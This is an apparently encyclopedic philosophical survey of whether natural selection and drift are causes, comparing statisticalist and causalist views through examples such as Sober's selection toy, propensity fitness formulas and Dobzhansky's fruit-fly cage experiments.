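A higher-order effect can be very regular even if the events beneath it are not. Walsh and colleagues take an example from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who explained why a drop of purple dye (potassium permanganate) spreads through a glass of water. If 100 molecules of dye are close to the left side of an imaginary partition and 20 are close to the right, and each is as likely to move one way as the other, about 50 will cross to the right and about 10 to the left. The dye spreads out, although no molecule tends to move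 towards the clear water and there is no force of diffusion. We can explain the spreading by how the movements were distributed, without knowing what moved any particular molecule.

Walsh and colleagues accept that wholes can be causes. The air pressure in a balloon, for example, sums up the collisions of its molecules, and it can burst the balloon. In their view, selection differs because the births and deaths in a population logically guarantee the new frequencies, whereas the collisions cause the burst without guaranteeing it, since the rubber might have been stronger.

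This is right about births and deaths, but differences in fitness exist before anyone has died. The A's better prospects do not logically guarantee that more of them survive, because drift can produce a different outcome. A difference in fitness therefore seems to be related to the later change in frequencies more as pressure is to a burst balloon than as two particles are to their midpoint. Statisticalists avoid this result by using "selection" for the change and not for the earlier difference in prospects. Causalists do not accept that usage, and the analogy gives them no reason to.

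The commitment about trait fitness is meant to close this gap. If the fitness of a type were the average of its members' vernacular fitnesses, it would seem to be causal too, much as the average weight of a crate of steel pipes affects how low a ship sits in the water. Walsh and colleagues deny that trait fitness is such an average, or that it can be defined by the properties of individuals at all.

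When two types have the same average number of offspring, one can still be expected to increase its share of the population. Suppose that members of both types leave two offspring and then die, but one type breeds at age one and the other at age two. After four years, a single founder of the early type has 16 living descendants and a single founder of the late type has 4. Population size can matter too, as Sober pointed out. Suppose that each A always leaves 2 offspring, while each B leaves 1 or 3 with equal probability. With one parent of each type, the A's will make up either two thirds or two fifths of the next generation, an average of 53%. With 50 parents of each type, good and bad luck among the B's nearly cancel out, and the A's expected share is 50.06%. The A's therefore have a clear advantage in the tiny population and almost none in the larger one, though each individual's reproductive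 prospects are the same in both.

Walsh and colleagues admit that this is not enough, because ages and numbers are themselves facts about the individuals in a population. They therefore add an argument from sampling. A fair coin and a biased coin may each give five heads in ten tosses. Walsh and colleagues compare an actual population to one such run of tosses, treating it as a sample from all the possible populations that a model covers. On this view, two populations could have all the same individual-level causes and still differ in trait fitness, because they came from different sources.

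The coins do not support so strong a conclusion. They match in their results but differ in weight or shape, which is why one is biased. They illustrate that actual births and deaths do not determine trait fitness, which anyone who thinks of fitness as a propensity already believes. If two populations matched in every causal respect and still differed in trait fitness, the difference would have to come from the modeller's choice of which possible populations to count.

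Statisticalists also argue that the models are neutral about what a population consists of, which is a weaker challenge to their opponents. The models apply wherever lasting types grow at different rates, whether the types are genes, competing investments, business practices or legal systems. A theorem of the geneticist C. C. Li is the simplest statement of this. The models are general because they leave out all specifically biological detail. But a model can be neutral in this way and still be causal. Newton's second law, for example, applies to both planets and pianos, and force is still a cause of acceleration.

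Matthen and Ariew have an answer to this comparison. A physicist can calculate the gravitational and electric forces on an object from its mass and charge, and can express both in the same units. A biologist studying an animal that is resistant to malaria, cares for its young, and is weak but quick has no general method for combining these qualities into a single measure of fitness, and has to count offspring instead. This difference between the two sciences is real, but it is not clear how much it proves. A physicist who had no theory of where a force came from could still measure it by the acceleration it produced, and would not deny that it was a cause.

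The two sides disagree most about the last commitment. A modeller must choose what to include, and in Walsh and colleagues' view one good model of a population may assign its types different fitnesses while another assigns them equal ones. A run of mostly warm years, for instance, may count as selection in one model and as drift in the other. They also assume, with most philosophers, that whether one thing causes another does not depend on how anybody describes it. If both models are correct, selection and drift cannot be causes. To avoid this conclusion, a causalist would have to call one of the models false and lose what it explains, accept a contradiction, or make causation depend on description, which Walsh and colleagues call heroic.

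Statisticalists accept that different causal models can describe the same system. One physicist may describe a system by its gravitational and electromagnetic forces and another by its masses, charges and distances, and the two descriptions agree. Statisticalists also do not think that vernacular fitness varies with the model. If two Darwinian models attribute incompatible capacities to the same organisms, at least one model is wrong, and its failed predictions will show this. "A is fitter than B" and "A and B are equally fit" are also incompatible if they concern the same quantity. But a forecast for the next eight years and a forecast for the next eight hundred can differ without either being mistaken, and in that case a causalist can accept both without contradiction.

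### What a theorem represents

The appeal to growth rates and theorems provoked an objection from Millstein, Skipper and Dietrich (2009), in *(Mis)interpreting Mathematical Models*. They accuse statisticalists of assuming that one can learn what drift is by inspecting the mathematics in which the term appears. An equation may be a theorem, true whatever happens in the world, and its being so does not settle what it represents. A piece of school algebra illustrates the point:

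(*p* + *q*)² = *p*² + 2*pq* + *q*²

Whether the equation describes a physical process depends on what people use it for. If *p* and *q* are lengths, it describes how a square divides into two smaller squares and two rectangles, which involves no causes. The same equation gives the proportions of the three possible combinations after random mating, which is a physical process, when *p* and *q* are the frequencies of two versions of a gene.

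Millstein and colleagues think biologists use models of drift to represent a physical process. They point out that some biologists devised alternatives to the usual model because they wanted more realistic biological assumptions. They argue that this effort would make no sense if drift were only a statistical outcome.

Matthen (2010), in *What is Drift?*, rejects both the claim that selection and drift are physical processes and the charge that statisticalists have misunderstood the role of mathematics. He says a metaphysical belief in the priority of individuals motivates the view: organisms live and die, and selection and drift are features of the totals. The centre-of-mass analogy is an argument of this sort, because it is about what happens in the box and not about how anyone writes it down. A statisticalist can account for the search for realism by saying that better assumptions also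 improve a summary. An actuary who includes smoking forecasts deaths more accurately without treating the death rate as a force that kills people. Statisticalists may also want to correct how biologists talk about drift, in which case the biologists' habits are not evidence against them.

Matthen's answer deals with the objection, but if the theorems don't show that selection is a summary, a causalist can accept all of them, and statisticalists have to argue from metaphysics alone.

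### How much the thesis denies

Other critics complain that statisticalism, once qualified, no longer denies that selection is a cause. Its defenders grant that organisms survive because of their capacities, that selection in Darwin's sense is causal and does not depend on anyone's model, and that some properties of wholes are causes. Huneman (2011), in *Natural Selection: A Case for the Counterfactual Approach*, credits statisticalists with showing that selection is not an extra cause on top of the interactions between individual organisms. However, he adopts a counterfactual account of causation, in which a cause is something the outcome depends on, and argues that selection consists in traits being causally relevant to changes in their own frequencies. If long legs had made no difference to a wolf's chances, they would not have become common through selection, and on Huneman's account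 this dependence is enough to make selection causal.

Matthen and Ariew themselves conceded in 2002 that there is stochastic causation at the level of populations, in which one thing changes the probability of another. They wrote that values of trait fitness "may thus be considered probabilistic causes". But they distinguished this from the causation found in fundamental physical processes, and denied that selection is such a process. They argued that selection proceeds intermittently and that it runs in one direction, whereas a fundamental process would obey the laws of physics equally well in reverse.

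They compared this to a pot of water on a stove. The overall flow of heat looks orderly, and heat never flows spontaneously from the boiling water back into the stove, but at close range energy passes back and forth between neighbouring regions. By their standard, then, the flow of heat is not a fundamental process either. Most causalists would be content if selection caused evolution in the way that heat causes water to boil.

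Statisticalists reply that they are arguing against a specific view. Walsh and colleagues describe this orthodox view as the claim that selection and drift are distinct causes that act on populations, that either can occur without the other, that each has its own kind of effect, and that the equations of population genetics measure how much each contributes. Statisticalists argue that a critic who says only that the traits of organisms affect their survival has given up that view. Their reply fairly describes what Sober and others maintained in the 1980s and 1990s, but it does not answer someone who regards selection as a cause but denies that selection and drift are distinct forces.

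In a note to their negative thesis, Walsh and colleagues go beyond describing what a class of models leaves out and claim that the causes of population change are all events involving individual organisms. If this is true, differences in fitness across a population have no effect beyond what each organism's own capacities do for that organism, and even a modest causalist claim that locates selection in the population is wrong. The narrower thesis that Ariew, Rice and Rohwer defended in 2015 does not depend on this stronger claim.

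## The causalist case: selection as a cause in populations or in individuals

Causalists agree that selection causes populations to change, but they disagree about whether the cause lies in the population or in individual organisms. They also disagree about whether the cause is a difference in overall fitness or in a particular trait, such as the length of a wolf's legs.

### Sober's theory of forces

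Sober's comparison of evolutionary theory with Newton's mechanics requires a zero-force state, which is how a population behaves when no forces act on it. He takes the Hardy–Weinberg law to describe this state. Suppose a gene has two versions, with shares of 60% and 40%, and the organisms mate at random. In the next generation, 36% have two copies of the first version, 48% have one of each, and 16% have two copies of the second. The first version's share is then 36% plus half of 48%, which is 60% again.

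Sober also takes from physics the distinction between source laws and consequence laws. A source law describes what produces a force. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, derives the attraction between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. A consequence law describes what a force does, however it arose, as when Newton's second law gives the acceleration. In biology, source laws explain why organisms differ in fitness. For example, long legs help a wolf where the prey is fast, and dark wings help a moth where birds hunt on sooty trees. There are many such laws, and each is local. The consequence laws are the equations of population genetics, which take the fitnesses as given and calculate the change. Sober can therefore agree with statisticalists that the equations contain no terms for legs or wings, since he expects the source laws to supply those causes.

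The strongest point in the theory's favour is that it distinguishes a population on which nothing acts from one in which opposing influences balance. In the worked example, suppose that one in six of the A's young mutates into a B. Selection alone would raise A's share from 50% to 60%, and mutation then reduces it to five sixths of 60%, which is 50%. A's share has not changed, but the A's would start to spread if the mutation stopped.

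The same example shows the limits of the comparison with forces. Selection alone would have raised A's share from 50% to 60%, and mutation alone would have lowered it to about 41.7%. If the two effects simply added up, A would have gained about 1.7 points, but its share stayed at 50%. When selection and mutation are both weak, as they usually are, the discrepancy is tiny, so a defender of the comparison can say that adding the forces is a good approximation. Brandon has a different objection: every finite population drifts, so a state without drift is a strange choice for what happens when no force acts.

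### Selection of and selection for

Sober's best-known contribution, the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, does not depend on forces. He illustrates it with a toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs with holes divide the tube into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small size, because they got through by being small. If the smallest balls were red, they would still reach the bottom.

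"Selection of" therefore describes the result, and "selection for" names the property that caused it. In the earlier example, where a harmless marking always accompanies keen eyesight, there is selection of marked animals and selection for eyesight.

Sober also used an example in which there is selection for traits but neither type gains on the other. In it, 100 organisms of type A are prone to disease and 100 of type B are easy prey. Disease kills 30 A's and 10 B's, while predators take 10 A's and 30 B's. Sixty of each type survive, and the types do not differ in fitness. Yet disease has favoured the B's and predation has favoured the A's. If a vet eradicated the disease and predators took the same numbers as before, 90 A's and 70 B's would survive, and type A's share would rise from 50% to 56%.

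Lewens (2010), in *The natures of selection*, argues that Sober's account is ambiguous about whether the force of selection in this example is zero or there are two forces that cancel. Sober sometimes seems to identify the force with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties. Lewens illustrates the difference with Sober's own comparison of fitness with life expectancy. A heavy smoker and a reckless motorcyclist may have the same life expectancy although they face different dangers. Similarly, the A's and B's have the same fitness although different traits help them to survive.

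One could answer that selection for each trait is a component force and that the difference in fitness is the resultant, as when two people push equally hard on opposite sides of a door. This removes the ambiguity, but it comes close to what statisticalists say about fitness, because disease and predation kill the animals and the difference in fitness only adds up their effects.

Lewens also argues that selection against variance in offspring number undermines Sober's way of separating selection from drift. In the earlier example of A's that always leave 2 offspring and B's that leave 1 or 3, the A's expected gain comes only from chance variation in the number of offspring that B's leave, and this sort of variation also produces drift. That makes it hard to regard selection and drift as two forces, one with a direction and the other without.

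The most recent causalist work takes up the choice that Lewens identified. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler compares definitions that require a difference in fitness with definitions that require only that some trait cause differences in reproductive success. He prefers the second kind, because biologists talk of selection even when its effects cancel out. One of his examples is Candolin's 2004 laboratory study of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect whose males have a broad, claw-like segment on each front leg. When males competed, large bodies helped them to mate, but large leg segments hindered them. Big males also tended to have big segments, so there was no net selection on segment size. A fitness-based definition would imply that selection was not acting on the segments.

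Marshall Abrams, who defines selection by fitness, has proposed a wording that covers such cases. Under it, selection also occurs when frequencies stay the same because the types are equally fit. Jeler convincingly objects that every trait that makes no difference to reproduction would then be under selection.

Jeler's own side has difficulty with a trait that both helps and harms. In another part of Candolin's study, females preferred males with large leg segments. If this preference exactly offset the disadvantage of large segments in competition between males, enlarging the segments would make no difference to overall mating success, and segment size would not seem to be a cause of it. Jeler therefore requires only that the trait be a contributing cause, one that affects the outcome by at least one route when the others are held fixed. With female choice held fixed, larger segments reduce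 mating success, so there is selection against them through competition between males.

This definition makes selection causal, but it does not by itself refute statisticalism. Walsh and colleagues already accept that organisms' traits affect how many offspring they leave. They deny that the fitness values in population genetics refer to such causes, and a definition that does not use fitness does not challenge that claim.

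### Selection as a sampling process

Roberta Millstein's *Natural Selection as a Population-Level Causal Process* (2006) also defines selection without using the word "fitness". It treats selection as discriminate sampling, which means that some organisms reproduce more than others partly because they differ physically. Drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which the physical differences are causally irrelevant to which organisms reproduce more.

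Sampling here means that some organisms out of a larger number become parents, much as some marbles are drawn from a bag. It doesn't require anyone to do the sampling. If half the marbles are sticky and a blindfolded person reaches in, the sticky ones are more likely to cling to the hand, so the sampling discriminates between sticky and smooth marbles. If the marbles differ only in colour, the sampling is indiscriminate. An indiscriminate draw of ten may still produce eight red marbles, and a discriminating draw may produce equal numbers of sticky and smooth ones.

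Millstein's definition of drift therefore depends on the process, not the result. In the worked example, 57 A's survived instead of the expected 60. If exactly 60 had survived, the deaths would still count as drift on her definition, but there would have been no drift on the definition of drift as departure from the expected result.

She places selection in populations mainly because it depends on variation, which is a property of a group and not of any individual. A wolf with long legs may catch a deer, but that hunt is not selection unless other wolves have shorter legs and do worse. If every wolf had equally long legs, each hunt could go exactly as before, but there would be no selection on leg length.

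A statisticalist can accept that selection involves a comparison but deny that the comparison causes anything. For example, a runner wins a race because she is faster than the others, but each runner's legs account for her own time, and the ranking follows from the times. Millstein therefore needs to show that something at the population level makes a difference. Some of her allies, including Reisman and Forber, appeal to experiments that manipulate selection.

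Stuart Glennan distinguishes causal relevance, in which an outcome depends on some factor, from causal production, in which one thing brings about another through a continuous process. He allows that facts about populations are causally relevant to evolution, but he finds production only in the lives of individual organisms. Millstein's *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity* replies that populations can be productive too, using Salmon's criterion that a causal process can carry a mark. A moving car can do this, because a scratch on it stays as it moves. A searchlight's spot moving along a wall cannot, because if someone holds a red filter in front of it at one place, the spot is white again further along. Populations meet the criterion because a change to their make-up persists in later generations.

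It is not clear how much passing the test proves. If a hunter shoots half the pale moths, the proportion of dark moths stays higher in later generations, but only because moths inherit their colour from their parents. Someone who thinks that all causal production takes place in individuals can explain why the mark persists by listing the parents.

Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, also object to the definition itself, arguing that it tacitly relies on fitness. Every mammal has a unique pattern of hair follicles. If hair affects survival, they say, so does the pattern, but it doesn't follow that there is selection between any two mammals because their follicles differ. One needs to know which differences matter and how much, and in their view a measure of that is a measure of fitness.

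The follicle example is weaker than it looks. Having some fur affects an animal's survival, but moving one follicle by a millimetre almost certainly does not. The difference between two follicle patterns is therefore usually causally irrelevant, and Millstein's definition already excludes it. Pence and Ramsey are right that biologists need to measure the strength of selection, but a process can be defined without specifying how to measure it.

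A harder case is an animal killed by lightning because it was standing under a tall tree. Its position physically distinguished it from the survivors and was causally relevant to its death, but almost everyone would count the death as drift. In 2024, Jeler proposed restricting which traits can be under selection. Intrinsic traits, such as leg length, qualify. So do positions and other external features if an organism's intrinsic traits cause them, as when an inherited liking for tall trees puts the animal in danger. Traits that depend on how the intrinsic traits of several organisms compare, such as being the tallest plant in a crowded field, also qualify. The position of an animal that just happened to be under the tree meets none of these conditions.

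### Fitness as a propensity

Other causalists keep fitness at the centre of their account, which makes them vulnerable to the old complaint that "the survival of the fittest" is true by definition. Biologists have sometimes invited this complaint by describing fitness in terms of reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". The circularity is especially damaging to causalism because a cause has to be distinct from its effect, and an organism's actual number of offspring cannot cause itself.

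Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered that fitness is a propensity, a view called the propensity interpretation of fitness. In the usual illustration, lightning kills one of two identical twins. The survivor leaves more offspring, but few people would say it was fitter. If fitness is a propensity, the twins can be equally fit, and "fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring" can explain something.

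Brandon measured the propensity by the expected number of offspring. For an organism *O* in an environment *E*, one multiplies each possible number of offspring, *Q*, by its probability and adds the results:

*A*(*O*, *E*) = Σ P(*Q*) × *Q*

A wolf with a 50% chance of no pups, a 30% chance of 4 and a 20% chance of 6 has a fitness of 0 + 1.2 + 1.2, or 2.4.

The formula fails in several ways. It gives the same value to the steady and alternating lines in Brandon's example, although the steady line grows faster. It also ignores the age at which organisms breed. Counting offspring can mislead too, because a bird may hatch so many chicks that all of them starve on food that would have kept a smaller brood alive. Pence and Ramsey describe a mutation in fruit flies that leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes them all sterile. Counting grandchildren would deal with this mutation, but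 in some other species sterility appears only after dozens of generations.

Brandon added a correction for variance in 1990, but left its form to be specified for each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the list of corrections may be endless, because organisms keep evolving new reproductive strategies in response to those of their competitors. We would then have many ways to measure fitness in particular cases, but no general account of what they all measure.

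Pence and Ramsey reply that these counterexamples refute Brandon's formula, while the idea that fitness is a propensity survives. They offer a new formula that looks at all the lines of descent an organism might found. Let *ω* be one possible future for its descendants, P(*ω*) the probability of that future, and *φ*(*ω*, *t*) the number of descendants at time *t*. Then, with a sum in place of their integral,

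*F* = exp( lim<sub>*t*→∞</sub> (1/*t*) × Σ P(*ω*) × ln *φ*(*ω*, *t*) )

The logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. Averaging them over the possible futures and dividing by the time gives a long-run growth rate, and the exponential converts this rate into the factor by which the line multiplies per unit of time. For the steady line, *φ* is 2<sup>*t*</sup> and *F* is 2. The line that alternates between 1 and 3 triples every two years, so its *F* is the square root of 3, about 1.73. The formula therefore correctly ranks the steady line higher.

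The formula is the individual counterpart of a growth measure that the demographer Shripad Tuljapurkar developed for changing environments, and that Cohen and Heyde applied to striped bass in the Potomac River. When there are no effects on later generations and variation is small, the formula reduces approximately to Brandon's expected number of offspring. Pence and Ramsey conclude that causalists now have a measure free of the known counterexamples, and that statisticalism has lost one of its main attractions.

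They acknowledge that the formula applies only where the strength of selection does not depend on how crowded the population is and where numbers do not fluctuate chaotically, though they point to more general models without these restrictions. The formula also requires that a line always have some chance of survival, which they call biologically unrealistic. In fact the requirement is stronger. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any positive probability that a line dies out reduces *F* to zero, and almost any wolf might die without pups. They suggest counting a line as extinct once it falls below some small number, but this helps only in models where a line can shrink for ever without reaching zero.

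A long-run measure can also miss selection that happens now. In the earlier example, every parent's young are half A and half B, so selection favours the A's only in the narrow sense. After the first generation, the descendants of an A and of a B multiply at the same average rate of 2.5. The founding A keeps its lead of 3 to 2, but the lead's contribution shrinks towards zero as growth is averaged over longer times, so both founders have an *F* of 2.5. The repair therefore suits Darwin's whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction better than the single factor that the dispute is about.

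A further doubt applies to every version of the propensity interpretation. Fragility explains why a glass breaks because fragility depends on the glass's structure, and fitness would similarly depend on how an organism's traits suit its environment. It is less clear what the probabilities depend on. Some defenders have suggested irreducible chance, as in quantum mechanics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that animal behaviour works this way, rather than having causes we don't know. If a wolf's 50% chance of having no pups only reflects our ignorance, physical traits such as the wolf's legs and lungs can still be causes, but the chance cannot.

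### Comparing individuals two at a time

Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg reject the propensity interpretation and look for the cause in those legs and lungs. In *Fitness, Probability and the Principles of Natural Selection* (2004), they argue that the theory of selection is not exclusively about populations. They say that reading it that way depends on a propensity account of fitness, which cannot be substantiated, and on unfounded parallels with thermodynamics.

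Causalists who locate selection in individuals treat fitness as a relation between two organisms in an environment. One organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the problems of living in that environment more fully than the other's do. The fitter organism will probably leave more descendants. These causalists derive claims about populations from many such comparisons, of which there are 4,950 in a population of 100.

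This view has a clear advantage in separating selection from drift. If the better-equipped wolf outlives its rival because it runs faster, the difference between them affected the outcome, and this is selection. If it dies in a rockfall that would have killed either wolf, the difference played no part, and its death is a matter of drift. Bouchard and Rosenberg think that one can draw this distinction only by comparing individuals, not from population statistics alone. The view also avoids the circularity, provided that one can describe the problems set by the environment without mentioning reproduction.

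That proviso is the view's main difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that talk of design problems is metaphorical, and that if we take it literally, every problem seems to be part of the one problem of leaving descendants. There may also be as many problems as there are features of the environment that affect survival. The view then faces the difficulty that Matthen and Ariew raised about vernacular fitness, which is that comparisons do not give amounts, so deriving claims about populations requires more than pairwise comparisons.

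Some comparisons of fitness between two individuals also depend on the rest of the population. In Fisher's account of the sex ratio, whether a parent inclined to have sons is fitter than one inclined to have daughters depends on which sex is scarcer. Bouchard and Rosenberg can say that the other animals are part of each parent's environment. But then the proportion of males, a property of the population, helps to determine what happens to individuals, and Millstein can count it as a cause.

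Defenders of the individual-level view need not accept this. They can reply that animals interact with other animals, not with a sex ratio, and that a son born when males are scarce does well because he meets many females and few rivals. Bourrat (2019), in *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals*, defends the individual-level view in an exchange with McLoone about what follows from Otsuka's causal graphs of selection. He lists Bouchard and Rosenberg, Glennan, and Otsuka on that side, and Millstein, Reisman and Forber, and Stephens on the population-level side. The two sides can differ very little. In the sex-ratio case, both agree that changing the proportion of males would change how well a son does, and they disagree only about whether the proportion is itself a cause or a summary of the meetings that are the causes.

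## Whether changing selection changes populations: the test by intervention

If a cause is something one could manipulate to change an outcome, as interventionists hold, experiments should be able to show whether selection is a cause. Reisman and Forber (2005), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, answered the statisticalist papers of 2002 on this basis. Their argument has three premises:

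1. If an appropriately controlled manipulation of *A* results in a systematic change in *B*, then *A* is a cause of *B*.
2. Experimenters can manipulate selection and drift in this way.
3. When they do, populations change systematically.

It follows that selection and drift cause populations to change. The word "controlled" in the first premise excludes experiments like pushing a barometer's needle down whenever dark clouds gather. A storm would regularly follow, but only because dark clouds and storms go together. A statisticalist who accepts this premise has to deny either that experimenters manipulate selection or drift, or that the change in the population is a separate effect of what they do.

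### Twenty cages of fruit flies

Reisman and Forber take their example of manipulating drift from Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky's *An Experimental Study of Interaction between Genetic Drift and Natural Selection* (1957). The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has several forms of its third chromosome, which differ in the order of their genes. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky crossed Texas flies that had the Pikes Peak form with California flies that had the Arrowhead form. They used the descendants to found 20 populations, each with about 50% of each form. Ten populations had 4,000 founders each, and the other ten had only 20 each. All lived in similar cages, and the small populations soon multiplied until their cages were as crowded as the rest.

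After about a year and a half, Pikes Peak had become rarer in every cage. Its average share was roughly 30% in both sets of populations, but it varied more among the cages with fewer founders. The share ranged from about 20% to 35% in the cages with 4,000 founders, and from about 16% to 47% in those with 20.

The fall common to all the cages bears on selection, because if the share of Pikes Peak had been as likely to rise as to fall in each cage, the probability of 20 falls out of 20 would have been about one in a million. The difference in scatter bears on drift, because the experimenters deliberately varied only the number of founders. Each fly has two copies of the chromosome, so 20 founders carry 40 copies and 4,000 founders carry 8,000. In a random draw of 40 copies, the share of Pikes Peak typically differs from 50% by about eight percentage points, compared with about half a point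 in a draw of 8,000.

However, these accidents at the founding do not fully explain the final scatter, because selection should have reduced the initial differences. Flies with one chromosome of each form did best, so selection pushed every population towards an intermediate share. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky attributed the lasting differences to the rest of the flies' genes. Twenty founders carry only a small, random sample of the genetic variety of Texas and California flies, and a chromosome form's advantage depends on the other genes that accompany it. Selection therefore worked differently from cage to cage, which is why their title refers to an "interaction".

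This makes the experiment hard to use as evidence that selection and drift are two forces, each with its own kind of effect, because changing the number of founders changed the accidents of sampling and, through them, selection. The result is still compatible with the claim that the number of founders was a cause of the scatter, since causes often work through intermediate steps.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about selection than about drift, because conditions were the same in all the cages, so nobody manipulated selection. Sewall Wright and Dobzhansky published a better example in 1946, an experiment on the same species with two chromosome forms called Standard and Chiricahua. In cages at 25°C, Standard rose to about 70% of the chromosomes. At 16.5°C, the shares hardly changed. The experimenters could turn Standard's advantage on or off by setting the temperature, and the population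 changed much only when the advantage was on.

Biologists can also manipulate a trait directly. In *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, Otsuka (2016) cites Malte Andersson's 1982 field study of widowbirds, African birds whose males grow very long tails. Andersson shortened some males' tails and lengthened others', and found that longer tails improved a male's chances of mating. Observation alone could not have shown this, because well-fed males might both grow longer tails and father more young, in which case tail length would correlate with reproductive success without contributing to it. Otsuka points out that selection would then produce no evolutionary response in tail length, because the offspring would not inherit their fathers' better diet.

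Andersson's experiment shows that a trait affects reproduction, which statisticalists already accept. Otsuka separates this from the disputed question of whether a difference in fitness affects what happens to a population.

### What the experimenter changed

Walsh and colleagues can give the same reply to all such experiments. An experimenter who starts a cage with 20 flies acts on those flies, and the later frequency of Pikes Peak chromosomes only summarises what happened to the flies and their descendants, as the centre of mass summarises the positions of the particles.

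Some manipulations fit this description. If someone removes 25 of the 50 B's from the population in the worked example, the share of A's always rises at once from 50% to 67%. This is a controlled manipulation with a systematic result, but the removal does not bring about the new share by any process, because having 50 A's and 25 B's is the same thing as having a 67% share of A's. The first premise therefore needs a restriction, which interventionists normally make, that *A* and *B* be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other or true by definition once the other is.

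The founding of the cages fails this condition for the share of Pikes Peak among the founders, which followed by arithmetic once the experimenters had picked 20 particular flies. It meets the condition for the share a year and a half later, which did not follow from that choice by arithmetic. If Pikes Peak had killed every fly that carried it, its share would have fallen to zero in all the cages, and the number of founders would have made no difference to the scatter. The experimenters could not work out from definitions whether the two sets of cages would still differ after many generations of breeding, so they had to wait to find out.

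A statisticalist could answer that small samples scatter more widely for mathematical reasons, as they do with coin tosses. The mathematics gives the expected scatter for a given number of independent draws, but the draws have to take place, and it was a physical fact about the experiment that there were 40 in one cage and 8,000 in another.

Forber and Reisman (2007), in *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?*, acknowledge that one can accept the manipulation test and still doubt that drift is a cause. They defend the causal view of drift against two such challenges. One is that drift has no direction. Using only 20 founders does not let an experimenter make Pikes Peak more common in a chosen cage. It only makes the cage more likely to end up far from the average. This is enough on Woodward's account, because a cause need only change the probability of its effect.

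The argument works only if "drift" means the chance process, not the departure from expected change. If drift is the departure itself, the number of founders causes drift, but drift does not cause the departure, because nothing causes itself.

"Selection" also needs a clear definition, because some modellers equate it with the fitness values and others with the covariance between type and offspring number. Suppose someone adds A's to the worked example until they make up 90% of the population. The fitness values stay at 3 and 2, but the covariance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and A gains about three percentage points in the next generation instead of ten.

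The manipulation is worse evidence for causalism on the covariance reading. When all offspring resemble their parents, the covariance divided by the average fitness equals the change in A's share (0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, and 0.09 / 2.9 is about 0.03). Someone who changes the covariance of type with the actual number of offspring has therefore already changed the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the covariance as a measure of selection's influence and not as selection itself, but warns that one can then no longer say that the terms of the Price equation represent causes. For Reisman and Forber's purposes, selection has to be something that exists before the births and deaths, such as a difference in how many offspring the types can expect.

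### The exclusion argument

The comparison with the centre of mass does not apply directly to a difference in expected offspring, because that difference exists a generation before the shares change, whereas a centre of mass changes course at once.

Statisticalists can still argue that the difference in fitness causes nothing in the meantime. Each organism's capacities and circumstances are enough to account for its survival and offspring, and all the births and deaths together determine each type's new share of the population. The difference in fitness consists of facts about those same organisms, so it seems to add no further cause.

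This is a version of the exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim developed in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a person's desire for a drink depends entirely on a brain state, and this brain state is enough to make the person's arm reach for a glass. The desire then appears to be an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the real cause without causing anything itself.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober replied in *Epiphenomenalism: The Do's and the Don'ts* (2007) by asking how one would test such a claim. They use the biologist August Weismann's experiments on mice as an example. Parents with long tails tend to have offspring with long tails, and the question is whether the parents' tails themselves cause this. Weismann cut off the tails of mice and bred from them, and the young had normal tails. A test like this must hold fixed any common causes, meaning anything that affects the tails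 of both generations. Weismann's operation did so because it altered the parents' tails but not their reproductive cells.

Shapiro and Sober argue that the exclusion argument relies on a different and impossible test, which is to change the higher-level factor while holding fixed the lower-level facts on which it depends, and see whether this makes a difference. For example, heating the gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure, but nobody can heat the gas while keeping every molecule at its old speed, because the temperature depends on those speeds. If this were the right test, temperature would cause nothing, and neither would anything else made of smaller parts, including organisms, whose capacities depend on their cells.

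The proper test in the worked example is to change the relative fitness of A and B and see what follows. Suppose a new diet brings every A and every B to an expected 2.5 offspring. The 100 parents can still expect 250 young, but A's share will probably stay close to 50% instead of rising to about 60%. If the diet instead doubles the expected numbers, to 6 and 4, A's share will still rise to about 60%. The change in shares depends on the ratio between the types' expected numbers of offspring, so a diet can change every individual's prospects without affecting the shares' change if it keeps that ratio the same.

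This reply faces a technical difficulty that Michael Baumgartner raised for interventionism in general. An intervention on *X* is supposed to affect *Y* only through *X*, but heating the gas also changes the speeds of its molecules, which affect the pressure too. Read strictly, the definition therefore rules out interventions on temperature, or on a difference in fitness. Woodward later revised his account so that an intervention on *X* may also change whatever *X* non-causally depends on. The revision is reasonable, since a theory of causation should allow that a rise in temperature can raise pressure, but critics can say that it assumes what Kim denied.

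Even if the reply succeeds, it removes an objection to population-level causes without showing that selection is best described as a population-level cause. Bourrat doubts that it is. In *Natural selection and drift as individual-level causes of evolution* (2018), he agrees with Reisman and Forber that manipulation is an important step in identifying causes, but thinks it is not enough. He adds Woodward's criterion of invariance, which concerns how far a relationship continues to hold as conditions change.

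The relationship between the number of founders and the scatter is a useful illustration. Twenty founders could be ten males and ten females, or one male and nineteen females. In the second case, half of all the genes in the next generation come from a single male, so chance has much more scope. Population geneticists allow for this with an effective number:

4 × males × females / (males + females)

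The formula gives 20 for the equal group and 3.8 for the group with one male. The expected scatter from sampling in that generation is therefore more than twice as large in the second group, although both groups have the same number of founders. Predicting the scatter under both arrangements requires knowing something about which individuals breed, which favours Bourrat's view that the causes are at the individual level. But Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree, and the relationship between temperature and pressure also holds only under certain conditions, such as a fixed volume. So a relationship that breaks down when the mating arrangements change can still be causal within its range.

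### Biology, causation and the meaning of fitness

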